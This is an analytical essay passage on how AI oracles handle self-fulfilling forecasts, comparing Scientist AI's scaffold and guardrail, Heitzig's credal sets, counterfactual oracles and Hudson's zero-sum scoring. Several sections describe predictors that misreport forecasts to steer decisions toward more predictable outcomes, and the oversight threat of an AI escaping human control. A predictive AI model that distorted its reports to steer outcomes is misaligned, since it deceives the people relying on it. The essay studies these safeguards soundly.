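Bengio and colleagues also define what it would mean for a predictor to have no preference. In one of their examples, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A predictor that favoured position +5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Swapping left and right leaves the rules unchanged, so a predictor with no preference should give mirror-image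 forecasts. If it announces 75% at +3, it must announce 25% at −3. The predictor that favours +5 fails this test because it announces 75% in both places.

The definition has gaps, as they acknowledge. A predictor that always pulled the marker towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. The founder's case is harder. Her investors don't react to good and bad forecasts in mirror-image ways, so swapping success and failure would also change how forecasts affect the outcome, and the comparison couldn't be used to detect a predictor that favoured one of them.

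### How the scaffold finds its candidates

The predictor must also account for the influence of its own answers, so it treats a released answer as an *intervention*, something that a person or program sets from outside. This matters if high forecasts have mostly gone to strong companies. A predictor that treated a forecast of 0.9 as ordinary evidence would conclude that the company was probably strong. If it treats the 0.9 as an intervention, it may change its estimate of what investors will do next, but not of how good the product already is.

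For a question y and background information x, the scaffold can then ask what would happen if it released the answer q. The answer is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. This is the familiar condition g(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of people's real reactions. In the founder's case, an accurate predictor would lead the scaffold to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The predictor only says what would follow each announcement, so, as Heitzig observes, the problem of having several answers now arises in the scaffold.

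If no answer is consistent, the scaffold may release the one that comes closest. In the earlier traffic example, where a forecast of 50% or more cuts the chance of a jam from 70% to 20%, the scaffold would announce a number just under 50%. That forecast would be off by about 20 percentage points, while a forecast of 50% would be off by 30.

All this depends on accurate answers to questions about announcements that nobody has made. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design, describes getting such answers as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training records. That could teach the predictor about how forecasts influence people in general, but much less about how they influence this founder's investors.

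### A welfare rule that counts only harm

Under Requirement 5.19 of the paper, every selection outside the predictor, including any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, must follow "explicit, audited criteria". Acceptable criteria include the predictor's training loss, its calibration on past data, and how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition. The scaffold may also prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event that people have specified in advance.

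Choosing by predicted harm is the welfare rule with

W(q) = −Q(H | do(answer = q))

so W counts one harm and nothing else. If H is the startup's failure, the scaffold announces 0.9. If H is a loss of more than 5 units for the investors, it announces 0.1 under the stakes supposed earlier, because a different definition of harm can reverse the choice.

The paper's own examples of H are much more serious. They include an AI system escaping human oversight and a single actor gaining more than a specified amount of economic, computational or political resources. A forecast about one startup would hardly affect either, so the founder's three forecasts would be practically tied. As with any catastrophe-only measure, the published criteria need to specify how small a difference in harm the scaffold should ignore and what should decide the choice instead.

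A criterion that sounds neutral can also settle the choice by accident. All three of the founder's forecasts meet the consistency condition exactly, but the predictor can output only binary numbers of limited precision. With eight binary digits, the nearest it can output are about 0.1016, 0.8008 and 0.8984. On Heitzig's curve, these miss the condition by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points. A scaffold that preferred the closest fit would announce 0.8008 only because of rounding.

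In LawZero's overview, published in March 2026, before the paper, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested instead that the choice could be "blind to the consequences", for example by picking the prediction that commits the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the founder would be told 0.8, and the newspaper's AI that could truthfully forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would announce 60%. A scaffold that chose by predicted harm would announce 10%, which is plainly better for the depositors, but it would also be deciding whether their bank was likely to survive.

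Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing by harm puts some agency into the system. They defend this on the grounds that the agency is in a program people can read and audit, rather than hidden inside the predictor. Their requirement would also permit a blind rule, such as Heitzig's formula.

### A guardrail that can withhold the answer

After the scaffold picks a forecast, a *guardrail* determines whether to release it. The guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of H if the scaffold releases the forecast and the probability of H if it releases nothing. It compares the two in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability h are ln(h/(1 − h)), which is 0 when h = 1/2 and rises with h. If releasing the forecast would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, the guardrail withholds it.

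Suppose H is the startup's failure and α is 1:

| Forecast | Chance of failure | Log-odds of failure | Change from silence | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.41 | | |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | +1.79 | withholds |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.79 | releases |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.60 | releases |

This gives the founder some protection against mistakes. Suppose the predictor's estimate of her curve is half a percentage point too low, so the scaffold misses both hopeful forecasts and finds only a bleak one, which the guardrail withholds. She loses the 90% chance she could have had, but she keeps her baseline of 40% instead of falling to 10%.

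Using log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare events than common ones. With α at 1, it would block a forecast that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised the founder's chance of failure from 60% to 80%. That seems right for catastrophes and much too permissive for ordinary losses. Designers also have to set a floor for probabilities, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. If the floor were one in 100,000, the guardrail would treat one in a million and three in a million as the same number and release the disaster forecast.

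Small increases can also add up. Five related answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass the guardrail's rule for single answers, but together they would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 48%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, on the total risk that the system's answers add. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that even a perfectly honest predictor would keep the system within this limit, since the rule for single answers doesn't ensure it. They suggest dividing the total among the answers as one remedy. For example, a total of 1 spread over 1,000 answers would allow each to add 0.001.

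### When silence does harm

The guardrail counts only the harm that an answer adds compared with withholding it. It gives a forecast of 0.9 no credit for cutting the founder's chance of failure from 60% to 10%, and it can never require the scaffold to answer. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that withholding is the cautious option because nothing happens by default, and they say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Flood forecasting is one such case, and the European Central Bank's situation in 2012 was another.

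Another problem is that the guardrail allows more harmful forecasts when silence itself does more harm. In the founder's case, investors who know how the guardrail works may take silence as a sign that the oracle had only bad news. Suppose this lowers her chance of success without a forecast from 0.4 to 0.2. A forecast of 0.1 then raises the log-odds of failure by only 0.81, compared with 1.79 before. This is below the threshold of 1, so the guardrail releases the forecast.

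### How much a wrong estimate can steer

The scaffold gets its harm estimates from the predictor, so an error in those estimates can change which forecast comes true. Suppose H is a serious accident somewhere in the founder's industry. Its true probability is 2.0% after a forecast of 0.9 and 2.1% after a forecast of 0.1. If the predictor estimates the first figure as 2.2%, the scaffold announces 0.1 instead of 0.9, which lowers the founder's chance of success by 80 percentage points. The mistake adds only 0.000004 to the predictor's expected squared error on H. The guardrail won't catch the mistake because it uses the same estimates and stops only large increases.

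Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. They imagine a predictor that judges whether each message from a mental-health chatbot is safe. To harm 100 healthy users badly, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. Suppose that, among predictors with similar training loss, 1% would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training never rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers cause, so it has no direct way to favour the rare predictors that make all 10,000 errors.

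Their safety theorem puts this more carefully and doesn't assume independence. It says that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here a predictor is dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has screened them, add more risk of H than the total limit allows. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when parameters are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. According to the paper, nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, which would refute the claim that R is small if they found many but couldn't prove it.

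The argument is much weaker for the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. The founder's prospects depend on a single comparison, and one small error can reverse it. With the same illustrative figure of 1%, one predictor in 100 would make that error. One false belief, for example that investors panic easily, could also tilt thousands of comparisons in the same direction. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement issued with the paper, says that the safety case doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, and that it also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems that use the predictor as a component.

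### Who defines the harm, and who controls the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people, calling it a very difficult normative question that they don't resolve. They say a definition that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think H can be imperfect in their design because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and is never used to train the predictor. If H's wording is ambiguous, the predictor should give some weight to each plausible reading, and a dangerous reading then pushes the guardrail towards withholding.

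This is a good answer as long as H only blocks answers. When the scaffold also ranks answers by H, it starts to optimise against the definition. It has little to exploit when choosing among three forecasts. But Requirement 5.19 also covers choices among other kinds of output, and a scaffold that compared thousands of differently worded answers might well find one that scored low on H because of a flaw in the definition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will fall into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Such failures would be likely in a scaffold that searched this widely.

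*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of two earlier papers on the programme, argues that the case for a predictor without goals applies only while nobody attaches a scaffold that gives it goals. No theorem about training can settle whether someone will, because that is a question of governance. The 2026 paper partly addresses this by setting requirements for the scaffold, but the company running the system still has to follow them. The theorem covers a predictor with its guardrail, but not an untrusted AI agent that a real scaffold could also call on.

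Bengio wants to go further in that direction. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice.

### What an audit would have to record

Requirement 5.19 calls for audited criteria but doesn't specify what the auditors should receive. To check the founder's forecast, they would need at least:

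- the exact wording of H, the order of the criteria, the threshold α, and the rule for near-ties, all fixed before she asked her question;
- the version of the predictor, and the scores that led the developers to choose it over other versions;
- every number that the scaffold tested and the result that the predictor expected from it, since a coarse search could have missed 0.8 and 0.9;
- the predicted chance of H after each candidate and after silence, with the background information that the scaffold supplied;
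- the criterion that settled the choice, and whether the guardrail then withheld the answer.

Auditors could check much of this by running the predictor again. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same version should give the same answer to the same question. But it may average over randomly sampled explanations, so the record would also need to include the random seeds.

If the operator published the record alongside the forecast, investors would see 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 listed together. They would then be reacting to a different announcement, and 0.9 might no longer come true. The operator could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record immediately and the record itself once the outcome was known. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered the record.

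Even a complete record can't show whether the predictor was right about the forecasts the scaffold rejected, because nobody heard them. A lottery between nearly tied forecasts would provide that evidence, because some founders would hear each one. The lottery would be hard on a founder who drew a forecast of 0.1 when 0.9 was also available, though she would learn this afterwards.

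## Designs that leave the predictor nothing to choose

An audit can confirm that the scaffold followed its published criteria, but any criteria that select a single forecast for the founder also determine her prospects. Heitzig proposed in June 2026 that the oracle instead report a *credal set*, which is a set of probabilities. A formula fixed in advance for all questions would produce the set.

### A set that stays true in all its parts

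Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle has announced the set C. If C contains one number p, then f(C) is g(p), as before. If C is empty, the oracle has announced nothing, so f(∅) is the baseline.

It might seem enough to require that f(C) lies somewhere in C. But the whole range from 0 to 1 always meets that condition while telling people nothing, and many other sets may meet it too, so the oracle would again have to choose. Heitzig therefore calls a set *strongly self-consistent* only if

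C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The right-hand side, which Heitzig writes as F(C), is the set of probabilities that would result if the oracle announced each possible part of C, from nothing to all of C. C must contain exactly these probabilities. So if a newspaper repeats only part of the answer, the resulting probability is still in C.

A larger set has more parts, so adding numbers to C can add numbers to F(C) but cannot remove any. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any such operation has a smallest fixed point, which lies inside all its other fixed points. The proof uses *sealed* sets, which are sets C such that F(C) lies inside C.

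1. The range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let L be the numbers that all sealed sets have in common.
2. L lies inside every sealed set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(L) is therefore inside every sealed set, and so inside L. That makes L sealed.
3. Since F(L) lies inside L, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is sealed too. L must then lie inside F(L).
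4. L and F(L) lie inside each other, so they are equal. Every strongly self-consistent set is sealed, so it contains L.

Heitzig's oracle reports L. If nobody reacts to forecasts, L contains only the baseline, and the oracle gives the same answer as an ordinary oracle would.

The theorem doesn't require continuous reactions, so the oracle can report a correct set of numbers even when no single number would be correct. In the traffic example, the chance of a jam is 20% after a forecast of 50% or more and 70% after a lower one. If the chance is also 70% when drivers hear no forecast, the oracle reports the pair 20% and 70%. However drivers interpret that pair, the chance of a jam will be one of the two numbers.

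### Building the founder's set

To find L, the oracle can start with the empty set and apply F again and again. For the founder, this requires a formula for how investors react to several numbers at once. Heitzig supposes that they respond only to the lowest and highest, and that ambiguity unsettles them:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Here m is the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers, and w is the distance between them. The wider the set, the closer her chance of success stays to the baseline of 0.4. Heitzig made this formula up too.

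| Round | Numbers in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 |
| 4 | 11 numbers from 0.17 to 0.40 |

In round 3, 0.23 is her chance if the oracle announces 0.31 alone, and 0.27 is her chance if it announces 0.31 and 0.40 together. As the rounds continue, the numbers fill the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered isolated points above it, up to 0.40. The set never reaches 0.8 or 0.9 because it grows from a baseline below the tipping point.

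An answer with isolated points is awkward to report. It can also take a lot of computation, because a set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets. In the worst case, successive rounds would contain 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 numbers.

For yes-or-no questions, Heitzig suggests allowing only unbroken intervals. Suppose that the reaction curve is continuous and never falls, and that the reaction to a range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. To find this interval, the oracle only has to follow the sequence 0.40, 0.31, 0.23 and so on. The investors' dislike of ambiguity slightly violates the second condition, but the founder's interval is still 0.10 to 0.40.

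Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. For the founder, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

### What the sets cost her

Heitzig's formula also gives the founder's chance of success after each answer:

| Oracle announces | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| the smallest set, from 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
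| the even-handed set, from 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.9, under the welfare rule | 0.90 |

The smallest set is true, and no one chose it to hurt her, but it cuts her chance to little more than half the baseline. The even-handed set leaves her chance about the same as if the predictor said nothing, and 49 points lower than under the welfare rule.

The figure of 0.41 depends on investors reacting to the middle of the range. If they all looked at the top number, her chance would be 0.9, and if they all looked at the bottom number, it would be 0.1. The oracle's answer would be correct in both cases, so it would no longer determine the outcome. A journalist might determine it instead by writing "up to 90%" or "as low as 10%". A wide range could also do harm by itself. If the newspaper's AI announced that the chance of a bank run was between 10% and 90%, many depositors would probably withdraw their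 money immediately.

### What the designers still choose

Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but the oracle's designers still have to choose how to define the baseline. The founder's baseline could be her chance if no oracle existed, or her chance if investors know that an oracle looked at her company and stayed silent, which may be lower. Near the tipping point, a small difference in the baseline can change the interval a lot. A baseline of 0.79 gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90.

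The designers also decide which sets are allowed and whether to report the smallest set or the even-handed one. Heitzig calls the second decision a real modelling choice, between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-fulfilling forecasts alike. Given the investors' reactions above, that choice makes a difference of 19 percentage points to the founder.

Some variants would reintroduce welfare unnoticed. Heitzig rejects one that might seem kinder, which is to report the interval from her baseline to the nearest stable forecast (0.6 to 0.9 if her baseline were 0.6), because such an interval may not be self-consistent. In her case, announcing 0.6 alone would produce 0.54, which is outside the interval. Heitzig also points out that choosing the endpoint to suit an outside objective is the discretion the design was meant to remove.

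These choices are still less dangerous than an oracle's choice among forecasts, because designers make them once, for every question, before they know who will ask. The rule also treats success and failure symmetrically, so swapping them would give the mirror-image set. But it can still favor one outcome in practice. If most new companies start below their tipping points, the smallest set will be pessimistic for most of them.

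The rule also makes people's reactions harder to estimate, because the oracle must now estimate how they react to every set as well as every number. A biased estimate can therefore change the outcome under this design too. If the oracle estimates the founder's curve half a point too low and so misses both hopeful forecasts, the even-handed set shrinks to about 0.09 to 0.40, and her chance falls from 0.41 to 0.22.

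Computation is easy for one probability. The oracle can round the ends of its interval outwards to two decimal places, so the reported interval is never narrower than the original. Heitzig extends this to d linked quantities by approximating the answer with shapes whose sides face a fixed list of directions, and proves that the error is at most 3d/k, where k sets how fine the list is. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for ten linked probabilities, this bound requires a k of 3,000, which means a list of about 6 × 10³⁷ directions.

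### Forecasting a world without readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid self-fulfilling forecasts altogether with their *counterfactual oracle*, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Each answer has a small chance of *erasure*. In an erasure, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read what it wrote. Its reward is

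R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for the answer o when the outcome is F. The oracle earns a reward only in cases where its answer had no readers, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure. For the founder that is 0.4, and no second answer competes with it.

They tested this on the 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. A small neural network, trained only on erased answers, learned to forecast the profits of companies whose forecasts nobody saw. But its public forecasts were about 23% below the profits that followed, and more training didn't help.

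Heitzig objects that people consult an oracle so that its answer can influence them, and a forecast that assumes nobody hears it doesn't describe what will happen once they do. If the founder's investors read a forecast of 0.4, her chance would then be 0.31. A label explaining that the 0.4 assumes nobody reads it would keep the number from being misleading, but she would still need to know what will happen now that everyone has read it.

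A warning should predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the answers and make them false. If a factory has a 30% chance of a fire when nobody reads the forecast, the forecast should be 30%, so that the manager replaces the wiring and the forecast turns out too high. If the forecast had to stay true after the manager responded, it might have to be so low that the manager would leave the wiring alone.

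Erasures sometimes keep the manager from seeing a warning, and they make learning slow. To estimate the founder's baseline to within about one percentage point, the oracle would need about 9,600 erasures, which would take 960,000 similar startups if it erased one answer in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses to work out its answer, so people can read every real answer. The oracle's accuracy then presumably depends on how well that imagined world matches a real one where nobody reads the answers.

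Armstrong and O'Rourke add two practical rules. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people act on the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment when an erasure occurs, or the score will be meaningless.

Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can give only answers from a short list that people believe to be safe. This would stop an oracle from writing a manipulative essay, but it does little to help the founder. If the list contains just 0.1 and 0.9, the oracle's one-bit choice between them still determines her prospects.

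### Two predictors in competition

Another way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask the predictor what would happen under each possible response. A hospital could ask for a patient's chance of dying with intensive care and without it. The forecast can't change either probability, because the question specifies the treatment. But it can change which treatment the hospital picks, and that gives the predictor a new way to influence the outcome.

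Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives a case in which a patient's risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. To get the best score, a predictor should forecast a risk of 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so it can check the first forecast, which is accurate, but not the second, which is false.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker relies on one predictor and always takes the action whose forecast they like best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that honesty gives the predictor its best expected score. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. An honest predictor gets the first action chosen and has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.693. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses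 the second and the predictor's expected loss falls to 0.562.

Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and score each on how much better it does than the other:

score of A = s(A's forecast) − s(B's forecast)

where s is an ordinary proper score, applied only to the action taken. If A steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, B's score rises by as much as A's, and the gain cancels. Making the outcome less predictable cancels in the same way. A can gain only by forecasting the chosen action more accurately than B.

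When the two predictors disagree about an action, the decision-maker must also believe the more favourable forecast. Suppose both predictors falsely say that Othman and Sandholm's better action succeeds 20% of the time. If A switches to the true figure, 50%, the decision-maker believes A and takes the action. A's expected loss is then 0.693 and B's is 0.916, so A wins by 0.223. A situation where both predictors underrate the best action therefore can't last. Nor can one where a predictor overrates a bad action and the decision-maker chooses it, because the rival can win by forecasting that action truthfully, which doesn't stop the decision-maker from choosing it.

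Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and receives honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the result by accident. With many possible actions, the decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half is better, so 1,000 actions take about ten comparisons. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the rejected actions, but they may not gain by telling the truth about them either, unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random.

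The experiments used a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and Hudson deliberately allowed the training to reward predictors for influencing the choice of action. Predictors trained in the usual way became most accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy rose both for the chosen action and across all actions, and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of one model also undid steering the model had already learned, faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering did.

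Hudson hasn't yet shown that this works outside a toy world, or proved it for predictors with different information. If B has no information and always gives every outcome the same probability, its score is constant, so subtracting it from A's score doesn't change A's incentives. A is then rewarded for making outcomes predictable again. Large differences in information are unlikely when a model competes against a near-copy of itself.

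### Which fixed point would the competitors choose?

If one fund supplied all the founder's money, the predictors could answer her question with conditional forecasts, which would not require a fixed point. They might report a 90% chance of success with full funding and 10% without, and the fund would decide. Each of its options would have to specify an amount, because an option that just said "invest" could allow several self-fulfilling forecasts about how much the fund will invest.

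With thousands of investors, no single investor can choose the action "everybody invests". Each can ask what will happen if she invests, but the answer depends on the other investors, who are also waiting for a forecast.

Hudson has also applied zero-sum scoring to ordinary unconditional forecasts. One predictor publishes its forecast p. The second sees it and makes its own forecast, which stays hidden until the outcome is known. The second does best by reporting g(p), the true probability given what the public has heard. With squared error, the first predictor's expected loss relative to the second is

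(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)) − g(p)(1 − g(p)) = (p − g(p))²

Without the unpredictability term, only inaccuracy counts. For the founder, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all tie at zero. The published forecast will be honest, and the predictor has no reason to prefer an outcome that is easy to predict. But something still has to break the tie, and Hudson warns that the result could be disastrous, depending on how the tie is broken.

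As with retraining, the starting point can determine which self-fulfilling forecast the predictor reaches, and Oesterheld and colleagues add that the search method matters too. From a forecast of 0.6, retraining takes the founder to 0.1. If training instead follows the slope of (p − g(p))² downward, a forecast that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.8, because the gap between forecast and result is widest near 0.41 and shrinks on either side. With this method, starting at 0.40 leads to 0.1, while starting at 0.42 leads to 0.8. Both methods produce honest forecasts, and neither is designed to favor the founder's success or failure. But an engineer who knows the curve could choose the method or starting point that leads to the forecast the engineer wants.

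### Drawing lots

If several forecasts are equally honest, the operator could publish the list and pick one using a public source of random numbers that the oracle can't influence. People would then hear a single forecast and could coordinate on it as they would on any other.

A draw between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the founder an average chance of 50%, better than either of Heitzig's sets, and treats her and her rival equally. But the operator has to decide which forecasts to include, and adding 0.8 raises her average chance to 60%. In the game with 100 players, only one of the self-fulfilling forecasts is bad, so a draw with equal odds almost guarantees cooperation. For Ann, Ben and Carla, three of the four forecasts are good, so the chance is 75%. These odds depend on the number of forecasts of each kind, regardless of how much anyone needs the outcome.

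Choosing a forecast by lottery is hard to defend when nearly everyone wants the same outcome. A draw between a 10% and a 90% forecast of a bank run would select the 90% forecast half the time, even though hardly anyone wants a run. Designers could reserve the lottery for cases where people's interests conflict, but they would need a measure of welfare to identify those cases.

A forecast drawn by lottery must also remain true when people know how it was chosen. Investors who learn that 0.9 was drawn this way have no new reason to think well of the company, only a reason to expect others to act on the forecast. If even a few of them doubt the forecast as a result, the optimistic forecasts may no longer be self-fulfilling.

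### Publishing a menu

The operator could instead publish 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 together, explain that each would come true if everyone acted on it, and let people choose.

This works well if there are only a few choosers and they can talk to each other. Ann, Ben and Carla could see that any two of them can make the group safe, and bargain over which two will do it. A single fund could read the founder's menu and act on the forecast of 0.9.

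Showing people their options can also help when they disagree about aims. Zezulka and Genin describe an employment service with too few places on its best training courses. One side wants the places to go to workers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, for efficiency, and the other to those at highest risk, for fairness. A single risk score can't settle this, but estimates of each worker's prospects with and without training might. In Swiss data, the training tended to help high-risk workers more, so both sides could support giving them the places. Zezulka and Genin call such predictions public reasons, because people with different values can use them. The caseworkers can assign places one at a time, without guessing what thousands of strangers will do.

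The founder's investors do have to guess, and publishing the menu itself affects how they act. Under Heitzig's formula they respond only to its lowest and highest numbers, so her chance becomes 0.41 and none of the three forecasts comes true. Suppose instead that each investor picks one forecast and acts on it. If they split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, both forecasts turn out false, as happened with two competing oracles. The 0.9 forecast comes within one percentage point of being true only if about 99% of them pick it.

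A vote could settle on one item if the operator published the result and everyone followed it. The winning item would then be the announcement, and the voters, rather than the oracle, would determine W. The founder, the cautious investor and the rival would face the same voting cycle as before.

Without a vote, investors will look for a sign of what the others will pick, and the order of the menu is an obvious one. In the search experiment, a result's position strongly affected how often people clicked it, even though they had no reason to match each other's choices. Investors do have that reason, so even one who is indifferent to the order should pick the first item if she expects others to. A small habit of reading from the top could therefore lead nearly all investors to pick the first item.

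Randomising the order doesn't solve this. If everyone sees the same random order and picks the first item, the forecast is chosen by lottery. If each investor sees a different order, they have nothing in common to settle on. Listing the numbers from lowest to highest is a fixed rule, but it puts 0.1 at the top of every founder's menu. Labels raise the same difficulty, since "cautious case" and "full-support case" invite different choices. Describing 0.1 as a 90% chance of failure raises it too.

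A divided public may therefore need someone to choose for it. An elected board or a central bank could read the menu of forecasts in private, pick one, and publish it with the reasons for the choice. Investors would hear a single forecast, much as they would under the welfare rule, but the founder would know who chose it and where to appeal.
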